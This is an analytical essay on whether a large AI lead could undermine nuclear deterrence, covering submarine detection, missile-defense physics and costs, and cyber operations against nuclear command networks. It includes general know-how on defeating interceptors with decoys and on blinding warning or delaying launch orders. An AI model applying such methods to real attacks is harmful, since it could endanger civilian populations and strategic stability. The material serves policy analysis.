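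While a hunter searches for a submarine, the defender's sensors search for the hunter. If the defender finds hunters at an average rate *a* and the hunter finds submarines at an average rate *b*, the chance that the defender finds the hunter first is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the two rates start equal, tripling the defender's rate raises its chance from 50 to 75 percent. Even a hunter that finds a submarine is in danger, because the submarine can lead it past waiting sensors, a tactic navies call delousing.

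A defender can make a simple decoy by playing a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, and shallow water removes some of the details that would reveal the fake. If a hunter meets a decoy after every ten hours of searching and spends ten hours investigating it, the search takes about twice as long. Russia has advertised a more elaborate decoy, the Surrogat drone, which imitates a submarine and supposedly has a range of 1,400 kilometers, though nobody outside Russia can confirm how well it works.

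Defenders are also preparing for hostile drones. At an American exercise in 2026, the company Ultra Maritime combined a passive array with an active sonar buoy to detect them, according to TechRadar's *This company wants to stop underwater drones and even submarines*. Against satellites, a defender could jam the radar or create false targets, although it would need to know the satellite's precise position to make the fakes convincing. However, the ships and aircraft guarding a bastion cannot fight elsewhere.

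### Would a large AI lead make the ocean transparent?

Predictions of a "transparent ocean", in which submarines could no longer hide, vary widely. Asia Times reports that the researcher David Stupples expects AI to make this possible in the mid-2030s, and that Chinese articles have claimed a detection system could cut enemy submarines' chance of survival to 5 percent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, object that such a system would need many layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on the target submarines. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, in *Transparent Oceans?*, warn that countering future detection may be an "insuperable" task. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) concludes that physics keeps the seas far from transparent for now.

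Pimpale agrees with the skeptics that no single method is enough, but he estimates that by combining methods, a state with sufficiently strong AI could locate enough of a rival's submarines within two to four years. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that combining data from so many sensors is extremely hard, and that rivals would respond while the attacker was building the system. He did not rule out short periods in which one side could track the other's submarines well, as the United States did during the Cold War.

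Stefanick, one of the skeptics, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, partly because he expects detection technology to improve on both sides at about the same time. A large AI lead would undermine that assumption. If AI made one side's research ten times faster, that side could make 20 years of progress in two, so his forecast doesn't settle what would happen after a very fast takeoff.

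But several of his objections would remain. The methods also share weaknesses, so combining them helps less than it might seem. A slow submarine 300 meters down leaves little wake for radar to detect and is too deep for a lidar that reaches 200 meters, and a magnetic sensor has to come within a few kilometers to detect it. Besides analyzing sensor data, AI would have to find new physical signals or make existing sensors far better.

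Pimpale argues that defenders would struggle to keep up because designing and building a new submarine would take five to seven years even with advanced AI. But they could respond much sooner by having their submarines dive deeper or slow down, deploying decoys, or sending more submarines to sea. He therefore suggests hiding the detection system, perhaps by using Starlink communications satellites as radar receivers. Those satellites cannot produce the powerful pulses that radar needs, so a separate transmitter would have to send them, and the defender might detect the pulses.

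## Could missile defense stop the weapons that survive?

If a disarming strike missed one submarine or a few mobile launchers, the attacker would have to stop their missiles in flight. CSIS estimates, for example, that China's surviving mobile launchers would carry fewer than 30 working warheads in the 2030s. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists, one warhead exploding over a large American city could kill a million people. A defense would therefore have to stop almost every warhead.

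### Three phases of flight

A defender can try to intercept an intercontinental missile in three phases of its flight. In the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, the engines burn and the missile still carries its warheads. In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. In the terminal phase, they fall through the atmosphere for less than a minute.

Midcourse defense has the most time, but cheap decoys can defeat it. In space, there is no air to slow a balloon more than a warhead, so both follow the same path, along with spent rocket stages and loose insulation. The interceptor's infrared sensor first detects these objects about a minute before impact, as points of light, and cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds. An attacker can build aluminized plastic balloons that look like warheads to radar and infrared sensors. It can also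 put the warhead inside a balloon, or give every object a different shape and temperature so that the defender does not know what to look for.

The attacker could also blind the long-range tracking radars. A one-megaton nuclear explosion 400 kilometers up would create a cloud of ionized gas more than 400 kilometers wide, and the radars could not follow objects behind it. The American Physical Society considers such explosions within North Korea's reach.

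The atmosphere strips away light decoys, but only in the last ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes. Terminal interceptors therefore have to be close to what they protect. One battery might cover a city or a military base, but a country has far too many of both to defend them all.

A missile in its boost phase is bright and has usually not yet released any decoy balloons, but the defender has little time to reach it. An interceptor fired from land, sea or air typically has to start within about 500 kilometers of the interception point, fly at five kilometers a second or more, and launch within a minute of the missile first being detected. No American ship could get that close to a launcher in central China or Siberia. A laser beam would arrive almost instantly, but disabling a solid-fuel missile 300 kilometers away would take about three megawatts, roughly 50 times the power of the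 60-kilowatt laser that the US Navy is installing on some destroyers.

### The American system and its tests

The United States has one system for defending the whole country against intercontinental missiles, Ground-based Midcourse Defense. It has 44 interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. Radars track the missile and everything it releases, and a control center tries to pick out the warhead before launching interceptors. Each interceptor releases a kill vehicle, a device that destroys its target by steering into it.

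*Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests* (Lewis and Grego 2021) lists every intercept test from 1999 to 2021. Including one more test in December 2023, 11 of 20 tests were clear hits.

| Period | Tests | Clear hits | Decoys | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2002 | 8 | 5 | A large bright balloon in every hit, with two small dim ones in 2002 | Kill vehicle failed to separate twice; sensor cooling failed once |
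| 2004–2005 | 2 | 0 | None released | Interceptor never left its silo |
| 2006–2008 | 3 | 2 | None; balloons failed to deploy in 2008 | One glancing blow |
| 2010–2013 | 3 | 0 | Not listed | Guidance failed twice; kill vehicle failed to separate once |
| 2014–2019 | 3 | 3 | Balloons or a spent rocket stage in at least two tests | |
| 2023 | 1 | 1 | Not listed | |

Official totals are higher. The 2018 edition of the Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* gives 10 successes in 18 attempts, and the 2021 edition gives 12 in 19. In the one additional test, in 2019, the agency fired two interceptors and apparently counted both as hits. The first destroyed the warhead and the second hit another object, as planned. The agency also counts the glancing blow of 2006 as a success, while the Pentagon's testing office recorded no kill.

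The results have improved. All four tests since 2014 were hits, which would happen only about 6 percent of the time if each had an even chance of failing. But the conditions were much easier than those of a real attack:

- The testers knew when the target would fly.
- In every successful test, they picked a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background.
- Decoys were much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use the difference.
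- Only two tests, in 2017 and 2019, used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile.
- No test has involved several attacking missiles at once.

Each test costs $200 million to $300 million, and a failure is embarrassing, so the agency has reasons to test rarely and under easy conditions. The Navy, by comparison, test-fires about five of its Trident submarine missiles a year.

The United States does not seem to have attempted another interception with this system since 2023. Northrop Grumman, which builds the interceptors' boosters, described the December 2023 test as the last one planned. In June 2025 a new radar in Alaska tracked a live target resembling an intercontinental missile for the first time, but the interception was only simulated (Hair, 2025, *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)*). The Pentagon's testing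 office (DOT&E) lists no live interception by the system in the 2025 fiscal year.

DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* concludes that the system can defend the United States against a small number of missiles that carry simple countermeasures, if all its sensors are working. The office also warns that adversaries are developing new missiles faster than the Missile Defense Agency can build realistic targets and models of them. In December 2024, the office rejected the agency's test plan because the plan did not provide enough resources for future flight tests.

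A replacement, the Next Generation Interceptor, will carry several kill vehicles so it can attack several objects. Novelly (2026) reports in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* that motor problems delayed it by 18 months. CSIS gives 2029 as the target for the interceptor's first flight demonstration. The Pentagon expected 31 interceptors, including ten for tests, to cost $18 billion, or more than half a billion dollars each.

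### Why several shots may not be enough

A defender can compensate for unreliable interceptors by firing several at each warhead. If each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of success and they fail independently, the chance that four all miss is 0.5^4, or 6.25 percent, so four shots stop a warhead 93.75 percent of the time. The chance of stopping all of ten warheads this way is 0.9375^10, or about 52 percent. The defense would use 40 of the 44 American interceptors and still have about a 48 percent chance of letting through at least one warhead, enough to destroy a city.

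With only two shots at each warhead, the chance of stopping all ten falls to about 6 percent. According to TWZ's *This is exactly how the latest ballistic missile defense test worked*, mixed test results led American planners to assign at least two interceptors to each threat. The American Physical Society expects the defense to fire four or five at every object that might be a warhead. At four per object, a single missile that released its warhead and ten convincing decoy balloons could use up the entire stock of interceptors.

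The defender could save interceptors by waiting to see whether each shot succeeded before firing the next. If each interceptor had a 50 percent chance of success and the defender fired up to four, it would use fewer than two per warhead on average. No test of the ground-based system has used this method, and the system's sensors may not be able to tell whether an interceptor has destroyed a warhead or a piece of the rocket.

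Interception attempts, like strikes on mobile launchers, are unlikely to be independent, because interceptors of the same design can share a fault or home in on the same decoy. In 2010, two consecutive tests of a new kill vehicle failed because of guidance problems. As of 2019, 20 of the 44 interceptors carried one older type of kill vehicle, so a single flaw in that type might have disabled nearly half the force.

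Suppose such a flaw has a 20 percent chance of making every shot miss, and that otherwise each shot succeeds 62.5 percent of the time. Each shot still has a 50 percent chance of success on average, but the chance of stopping one warhead with four shots falls from 94 to 78 percent. If the defender took eight independent shots at each warhead, each with a 50 percent chance of success, it would stop all ten warheads 96 percent of the time. With the shared flaw, no number of shots could raise its chance of stopping all ten above 80 percent, and there would be a 20 percent chance that all ten got through.

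### Why interceptors in orbit have to be so numerous

Satellites can pass over the interior of Russia or China, so they could carry boost-phase interceptors to places that ships and aircraft cannot reach. But a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth quickly and spends most of its time too far from any given launch site. The defender needs hundreds or thousands of them to keep one within reach at all times.

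The number of interceptors a defense needs depends mainly on how long the missile's engines burn. The American Physical Society considered two North Korean missiles and an interceptor that accelerates at ten times the force of gravity to four kilometers a second. The interceptor reaches full speed after about 40 seconds. From then on, it has traveled roughly 4 × (*t* − 20) kilometers *t* seconds after firing.

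The liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 burns for almost five minutes. The defender could fire an interceptor 65 seconds after launch and would have to hit the missile by 285 seconds, so the interceptor would have 220 seconds, enough to travel about 800 kilometers. The solid-fuel Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170 seconds. Even if the defender fired 45 seconds after launch, the interceptor would have 120 seconds, enough to travel about 400 kilometers. An interceptor with half the reach covers a quarter of the area, so the defender would need four times as many against the Hwasong-18.

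The full calculation gives the same ratio:

| Attack | Firing almost automatically | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s at once | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s at once | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Stopping ten missiles launched together requires ten interceptors within reach at the same moment, so the constellation has to be ten times as large as it would be for one missile. Thirty seconds is very little time to decide whether a rocket is an attack, a satellite launch or a trick, but waiting that long more than doubles the number of interceptors needed against solid-fuel missiles.

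These figures leave out Alaska and the northern parts of the continental United States, because interceptors would have several seconds less to hit missiles aimed there. *Golden Dome* (Lamb and Grego 2025) estimates that a system would need about 40,000 interceptors to defend the whole continental United States against ten solid-fuel missiles without firing at false alarms. It puts the cost of building and launching the system at about $1 trillion. The physicists also assume that every interceptor works and that the attacker uses no countermeasures. But a missile could make evasive maneuvers or release its warhead while its last stage is still burning. A hit might also stop the missile without destroying the warhead, which could then fall and explode in Canada or another country along its path.

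The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes spending for the US Congress, designed a different system. Its *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that defenses matching President Trump's order for a national shield would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with the orbital layer accounting for about 60 percent. *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) explains that this layer would have 7,800 satellites and could engage about ten intercontinental missiles launched almost simultaneously. Each satellite would cost $22 million and last five years, because the thin air at 300 to 500 kilometers gradually drags it down. The United States would therefore have to buy about 31,000 satellites over 20 years.

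CBO's figure of 7,800 falls between the physicists' figures for liquid-fuel and solid-fuel missiles. The two studies assume different orbits, and such totals depend heavily on the missile's burn time, the interceptor's speed and the time allowed for a decision. But in both studies, the system costs hundreds of billions of dollars and can stop about ten missiles.

CBO also included ground-based defenses, among them three sites with 60 long-range interceptors each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. At four shots per object, those 180 interceptors could engage 45 objects. That many objects could come from fewer than five missiles if each released nine good decoys along with its warhead.

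The *cost-exchange ratio*, the amount a defender must spend to offset each dollar the attacker spends, also favors the attacker. The American Physical Society estimates that one more missile, at about $20 million, could force the defender to spend roughly 1,000 times as much. Commercial prices could narrow that gap considerably. SpaceX planned to build and launch 12,000 Starlink communications satellites for about $10 billion, or $3 million per tonne. At that price, an interceptor and its housing, at about 0.6 tonnes together, would cost about $2 million, less than a tenth of CBO's figure. The physicists doubt that a weapon could cost so little when it must work almost perfectly. Even if AI cut costs tenfold, as Pimpale expects, the ratio would still be about 100 to one.

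### Golden Dome

The American program to build such a shield is called Golden Dome. Trump ordered it in January 2025, and that May he said it would take three years and cost $175 billion. General Michael Guetlein, who runs it, has since raised the cost estimate to $185 billion.

Guetlein dismisses the much larger outside estimates. "They're not estimating what I'm building," he told lawmakers, according to Defense One's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds*. He argues that the analysts multiply the cost of older systems, while his program buys differently. He also said the Pentagon will not produce orbital boost-phase interceptors if it cannot do so affordably. Without the orbital layer, the system CBO analyzed would cost $448 billion.

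Outsiders cannot easily check his argument, because the Pentagon has not published the design and has refused CBO's requests for briefings. Todd Harrison, a defense budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, thinks that the gap is too large for better purchasing to explain and that the administration is building something much smaller than the order described.

Guetlein's own schedule supports Harrison. The first stage, due in 2028, will connect existing systems to defend against a "rogue nation" or a surprise attack on American leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). New technologies, including lasers and other directed-energy weapons, would follow by 2035. The 2028 version could not stop a large Russian or Chinese retaliation, and Guetlein has not said it could.

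The orbital interceptors are at an early stage. By August 2026, 12 contractors had passed ground tests, some of which involved propulsion or sending sensor data to an interceptor. Flight tests begin in 2027, when each company must show it can send an interceptor to a chosen point in space, which is much easier than hitting an accelerating missile. The first large tests of the wider system focused on software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

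A lack of money may slow the program further. Guetlein warned in August that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made it a priority (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). Congress provided $24 billion for missile defense in 2025, including $5.6 billion for orbital interceptors. Trump requested about $18 billion more for Golden Dome, but Senate majority leader John Thune indicated in September that Congress was unlikely to approve it.

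An adversary could also attack the satellites, perhaps before the United States had launched enough of them for full coverage. China has reportedly tested a satellite-based weapon (Novelly, 2026, *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome*).

### Interceptions in the wars with Iran

Recent wars have given missile defenses far more practice than any test program. In April 2024 Iran launched about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. The 99 percent interception rate that Aschenbrenner cites covers all three types of weapon. The American Physical Society looked at the ballistic missiles separately and found that about half failed on their own. Of the roughly 60 that kept going, about ten hit their targets and perhaps another ten landed too far away to count. This suggests Israel and its partners intercepted 60 to 80 percent of those 60. Lamb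 and Grego put the rate at 70 to 80 percent for Iran's attacks of April and October 2024 together.

In June 2025 Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel, and the Israeli defense ministry put the success rate of Israel's missile defenses at 86 percent. A defense with that rate would have only a 22 percent chance of stopping every missile in an attack with ten nuclear missiles. Wartime figures can also be too high. American officials praised the Patriot system's performance against Iraqi missiles in 1991, but a congressional investigation later found little evidence that it had hit more than a few.

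The 12-day war of June 2025 and the longer campaign of 2026 both used up interceptors that take years to replace. CNN reported in July 2025 that American forces had fired 100 to 150 THAAD interceptors, which defend against short- and medium-range missiles, in the first war. That was about a quarter of the American stock, and the United States was then buying only about a dozen a year. After the fighting of 2026, experts told Defense One that the United States had too few interceptors to deter a war with China. The ground-based system protecting American cities uses different interceptors, so these wars did not deplete it. But the wars show how quickly a defender can run out when it fires more than one interceptor at each missile.

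THAAD hit its target in all 16 of its intercept tests up to 2021. Lieutenant General Heath Collins, director of the Missile Defense Agency, told the Senate that THAAD and Aegis, the Navy's ship-based system, had performed exceptionally well in defending Israel. This is good evidence that a kill vehicle can hit a ballistic missile in combat, but much weaker evidence that missile defense could stop a nuclear retaliation.

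Iran's missiles traveled about 1,000 kilometers at roughly three kilometers a second. An intercontinental warhead travels ten times as far at more than seven kilometers a second. Several of Israel's systems intercept missiles inside the atmosphere, where light decoys do not work. In April 2024 Iran also gave advance warning, which let Israel, the United States and three other countries prepare. Most importantly, the warheads that got through were conventional, and a nuclear warhead can be up to a million times as powerful.

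An Aegis ship destroyed a target with intercontinental range in a November 2020 test near Hawaii, but the conditions were highly favorable, and the ship still had to move to a better position. Decoys would affect Aegis much as they would affect the ground-based interceptors.

### What AI could and could not improve

American commanders expect AI to speed up decisions in Golden Dome, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. During a large attack, software would have to combine data from many sensors, assign interceptors to missiles and check which shots had succeeded, within minutes. Better software could prevent two interceptors from chasing the same target while another warhead escaped. A machine-learning system might also detect hits reliably enough for the defender to wait for the result of one shot before firing again.

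AI could save the most interceptors by distinguishing warheads from decoys. Suppose ten missiles each release one warhead and nine decoys. A defender that cannot tell them apart would need 400 interceptors to fire four at each object. If AI correctly dismissed 90 percent of the decoys, about 75 would be enough. But if it also misclassified 2 percent of warheads as decoys, the defender would have an 18 percent chance of ignoring at least one of the ten warheads.

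AI could find such differences only with sensors that measure them, because no analysis can separate two objects that give the sensors identical signals. A heavy warhead may wobble or cool differently from an empty balloon, and a system that tracked both for 20 minutes might detect the difference. The attacker could respond by heating the balloons or changing how they spin. It could also keep its best decoys hidden until a war, as with decoy launchers on land.

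The American Physical Society says machine learning might save time in the boost phase by speeding up estimates of a missile's path and decisions to fire, though nobody has measured how much. Its figures suggest that if a government trusted AI to fire without 30 seconds of human deliberation, it would need 16,000 interceptors instead of 36,000 to defend against ten Hwasong-18s. By the rough formula above, firing as soon as a satellite detected the missile, 30 seconds after launch, would reduce the number to about 12,000. Even if the defender could fire at the moment of launch, it would still need more than 7,000. A system that fires automatically could also attack a harmless space launch over Russia or China.

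Faster software cannot lengthen a missile's burn time or keep a satellite over one country. An AI lead might bring lighter interceptors, better sensors or stronger lasers much sooner than the physicists expect, since they were judging 15 years of ordinary progress. It might also make a very large constellation affordable. The attacker could still add missiles or use delivery methods that bypass the defense.

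Striking first would make missile defense easier if it made it harder for the rival to launch its surviving missiles together. Other interceptors orbit into place about every 200 seconds, so a constellation built to stop one missile could stop ten launched further apart than that. Against ten solid-fuel missiles like the Hwasong-18, the defender would then need 1,600 interceptors instead of 16,000. Mobile launchers that had lost contact with their commanders might fire one at a time, but a surviving submarine could fire many missiles from the same place within minutes.

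## Could cyber operations prevent a launch?

An attacker would have fewer missiles to intercept if the launch order never reached the crews. Much of nuclear command and control now runs on computers, so a state with better AI might be able to interfere with retaliation without finding any launchers or submarines. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that cyber operations are the most plausible way for AI to threaten these networks. He also considers them the hardest to assess, and governments keep the weaknesses and defenses secret.

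### What an attacker might interfere with

*Blinding early warning* means stopping sensors from detecting an attack or their data from reaching anyone. The Russian and American rule that two kinds of sensor must detect an attack helps an attacker who wants to go unnoticed. Suppose the attacker has an independent 30 percent chance of blinding each kind. If leaders need both, the attacker has a 51 percent chance of denying them confirmation. If either is enough, the chance falls to 9 percent, but a fault in one sensor could then start a war. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay 2019) calls the underlying dilemma "always-never" because the weapons must always be ready when legitimate leaders order their use and must never fire otherwise.

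*Delaying orders* means that leaders know about the attack but cannot confer or reach the crews in time. This is difficult because an order needs only one working channel. An attacker with a 90 percent chance of blocking each of five independent channels has a 59 percent chance of blocking all five. To be 99 percent sure of blocking all five, it would need a 99.8 percent chance against each. Channels that share software are less safe because one flaw could affect them all.

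*Disabling the weapons* would have the longest-lasting effect, because the missiles would remain unusable even after communications recovered, but it would probably also be the hardest option. Missiles are mostly out of reach of outside networks, and an attacker would face a separate problem for each type of missile a state has. Lindsay warns that defenders also have to monitor research and procurement, where someone could tamper with a component before it enters service.

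*Corrupting trust* leaves information flowing but makes people doubt it. Crews unsure whether an order is genuine may wait for confirmation. The attacker cannot easily control this effect, because bad data could also convince a leader that an attack has begun. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay 2016) recounts how faulty computer parts, and once a training tape loaded by mistake, produced false signs of attack at the American air defense command. Gartzke and Lindsay reason that if something has happened by accident, it is at least technically possible to cause it on purpose. But officers caught those errors in time, and an attacker would have to fool such people too.

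### When a delay would be enough

Interfering with a command network does not by itself disarm a state. Gartzke and Lindsay discuss Canopy Wing, a secret American Cold War program that East German spies uncovered. Documents about the program described blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to issue false commands. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that the United States would have used such methods without also striking Soviet nuclear forces. A state that lost its communications would eventually repair its networks, expect an attack and hurry to prepare its weapons. The repairs would also make much of the attacker's knowledge of them obsolete.

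A delay could be enough if other forces destroyed the weapons before it ended. How long it must last depends on the weapons.

| Target | What the attacker must do during the delay | Rough length of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos, launchers in garrison | Wait for its own warheads to land | Up to 15 minutes |
| Mobile launchers in the field | Find and hit every launcher | Hours or longer |
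| Submarines at sea | Find and sink every submarine | Weeks or months, unless it is already following them |

The 15-minute delay is the difference between an intercontinental missile's 30-minute flight and the 15 minutes that Pimpale estimates leaders need to assess a warning and order a launch. If the attacker fired from close offshore, a delay would only be a precaution against leaders who decide unusually fast.

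Cyber operations would therefore help most against silos, which accurate warheads already threaten, and least against submarines. Cutting off a submarine's communications for hours would hardly help an attacker who needs months to find it. It may not stop the submarine from firing either. British commanders, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell them to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed.

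### Stuxnet, North Korea and Iran

Stuxnet is the best-known cyberattack on a nuclear program. The malicious software, which Lindsay attributes to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. It reached the plant's control computers even though they were not connected to the internet.

Stuxnet did limited damage. In 2010 David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it might have destroyed about 1,000 of Natanz's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. They inferred this from the number Iran removed, though such machines often broke anyway. Iran replaced them within months and continued to enrich uranium. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka called the evidence of significant damage inconclusive. By comparison, the 2025 bombing disabled nearly 22,000 centrifuges. Gartzke and Lindsay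 write that Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that defenders patched against it within weeks of its discovery.

A centrifuge plant was also an easier target than a nuclear force, because Stuxnet's operators could let the damage build up over months. An attack on a command network would have to work within minutes and on the first attempt.

The evidence from North Korea is weaker. David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in March 2017 that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile tests three years earlier. Sabotage could explain why the Musudan, a medium-range missile, failed in seven of eight tests in 2016, but the missile was also new and had a difficult engine. If such a missile failed 70 percent of the time without sabotage, it would still have about a one in four chance of failing at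 least seven of eight tests. Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on North Korea's missiles, doubted that hacking explained the failures, and older types flown in the same years mostly worked. In 2017 North Korea switched to a different engine and successfully tested missiles of intercontinental range. Even if the operation caused some of the failures, it did not stop the missile program.

The war that began on 28 February 2026 is a more direct test of disrupted communications. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that space and cyber operations had left Iran "without the ability to see, coordinate or respond effectively", according to Defense One's *Cyber, Space Commands were among 'first movers' in strikes on Iran* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that he did not explain what Cyber Command had done. *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, an early analysis from the Royal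 United Services Institute, gives one specific example, in which phone towers near the supreme leader were disrupted so that nobody could warn his guards.

Iran still responded, reportedly firing 170 ballistic missiles that day, including 20 separate barrages at Israel, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report* (2026). By one count, each barrage contained only two to four missiles. The institute says the main reason was the strikes on launchers and missile bases, although units that cannot coordinate might well fire in such small groups too. It also attributes Iran's near-total internet blackout to the regime, which probably wanted to prevent protests, so the blackout is not evidence of a successful American cyberattack.

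Iran had prepared to fight without central direction. The Soufan Center (2026) describes how the Revolutionary Guards were restructured into 31 separate commands. Robert Tollast of RUSI said in the Financial Times' *Military briefing* (2026) that local commanders had a good sense of what to do without orders, and that missile crews might be using field telephones or messengers. A nuclear-armed state could make similar arrangements, but letting local commanders fire on their own judgment would be much riskier with nuclear weapons. A nuclear force under tight central control may therefore be easier to delay than Iran's conventional missiles were.

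### What AI has changed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence, distinguishes finding a flaw from turning it into a working attack, and puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend at the latter, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Seven months is also the whole lead that Pimpale thinks the United States has over China.

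The improvement in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organizations, recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, so some of the increase may reflect more searching rather than a better model. In curl, a program that people and earlier AI tools had already examined intensively, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

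Hardened military networks may be more like curl than like a web browser, although far fewer outsiders have been able to look for their flaws. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulated network, the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no other model tested had done. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. A 30 percent success rate could be enough for a criminal who can try many companies, but a state attacking a nuclear command network might get only one attempt.

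Most of this evidence also concerns commercial or open-source software. Nuclear command systems include old and custom-built equipment with secret code, some of it isolated from outside networks. An AI cannot inspect code that its operators have not obtained, and an attacker who knows about a flaw still needs a way to reach it. Old equipment is not always safer, though. Admiral Cecil Haney, then the commander of American nuclear forces, told Congress in 2015 that the risk was increasing as key parts of the command system aged.

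AI has also begun to find weaknesses in cryptography, which matters because crews use codes to check that a launch order is genuine. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes improved attacks on a new signature scheme and on a reduced version of the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. In December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found more serious weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and restricted access to the findings. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the National Security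 Agency urged operators of national security systems to adopt such cryptography sooner.

The companies did not say whether the findings affect any state's nuclear communications. But the episode shows that laboratories in a leading state can secretly discover a weakness in systems that other countries rely on. Disclosure reduces that advantage because Russia and China can read the same announcement and adopt the same public standards, even though the companies withheld their methods.

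Defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws in their own systems. The United States is already incorporating it into the cybersecurity of its nuclear command systems, according to *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026). Technology companies wrote in an August letter that AI was giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, but they also predicted more attacks, and more complicated ones (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

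A lagging state may benefit from AI even without the best model. The startup AISLE claims that some small, freely available models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But even a modest gap between the two states' AI could leave the attacker with a usable flaw. If the leading state's AI finds 20 usable flaws, and the defender has an independent 90 percent chance of finding and repairing each, the chance that at least one remains is 88 percent. One remaining flaw would rarely be enough to block every channel, though.

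### An attack that nobody can rehearse

Lindsay expects an operation against a nuclear command network to require long reconnaissance, knowledge of the equipment and its users, and rehearsal. A rehearsal on the real network could look like the start of a nuclear war, so the attacker would have to practice on a model of it. Winter-Levy points out that the model would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge. AI could build the model faster and test many more variations of the attack on it, but the model would still lack a backup radio link the attacker had never discovered.

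The attacker may also lose its access before it is needed. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each month that a routine update removes that access. The chance that the attacker still has it would be 29 percent after two years and 5 percent after five. Pimpale expects the other weapons needed for a disarming strike to take two to five years to build, so the attacker would have to keep renewing its access and might not notice when it had lost it.

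Lindsay notes that networks change even faster in wartime, because they suffer damage and militaries switch to reserve modes. According to RUSI, cyber operations in recent conflicts have seemed most useful at the start of a campaign. That timing suits a disarming strike against silos, but it gives an attacker little hope of keeping submarines out of contact for weeks.

A cyber capability is also hard to use as a threat. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that a target can learn what to repair from a threat detailed enough to be convincing, while a vague one looks like a bluff. Revealing an intrusion usually ruins it, whereas a state can display its missiles without making them much less dangerous. Gartzke and Lindsay allow for exceptions, such as tampered hardware that the target could not replace during a crisis, but they generally consider cyber operations far better suited to winning a war than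 to warning an opponent.

If the attacker keeps its capability secret, the two sides may enter a crisis with different beliefs about what would happen in a war. The target refuses to back down because it trusts its deterrent, and the attacker refuses because it thinks the deterrent no longer works. Lindsay lists 21 ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation and considers this one the most dangerous, because it could bring even clear-thinking leaders to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) raises the same concern.

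The attacker may also overestimate its advantage. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a 2023 study based on wargames, found that overconfidence in cyber capabilities encourages more aggressive counterforce campaigns. An attacker with a 90 percent chance of blocking retaliation would still face a 10 percent chance of losing cities.

### If the target discovers the intrusion

Spying on a nuclear network can require the same access as preparing to disable it, and Stuxnet began as reconnaissance. A state that finds an intruder in its command system may therefore assume that an attack is coming, even if the intruder only wanted information. Gartzke and Lindsay think the discovery could also encourage compromise, because the state would learn that its position was weaker than it had believed. Timing probably matters a great deal, because in peacetime the state could repair the flaw and look for others,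 but in a crisis it might fear that its missiles would soon be unusable and fire them first.

Backup systems make discovery more likely, because an attacker trying to block every channel has to enter more networks. If it enters ten, and each intrusion has an independent 5 percent chance of discovery, the defender has a 40 percent chance of discovering at least one.

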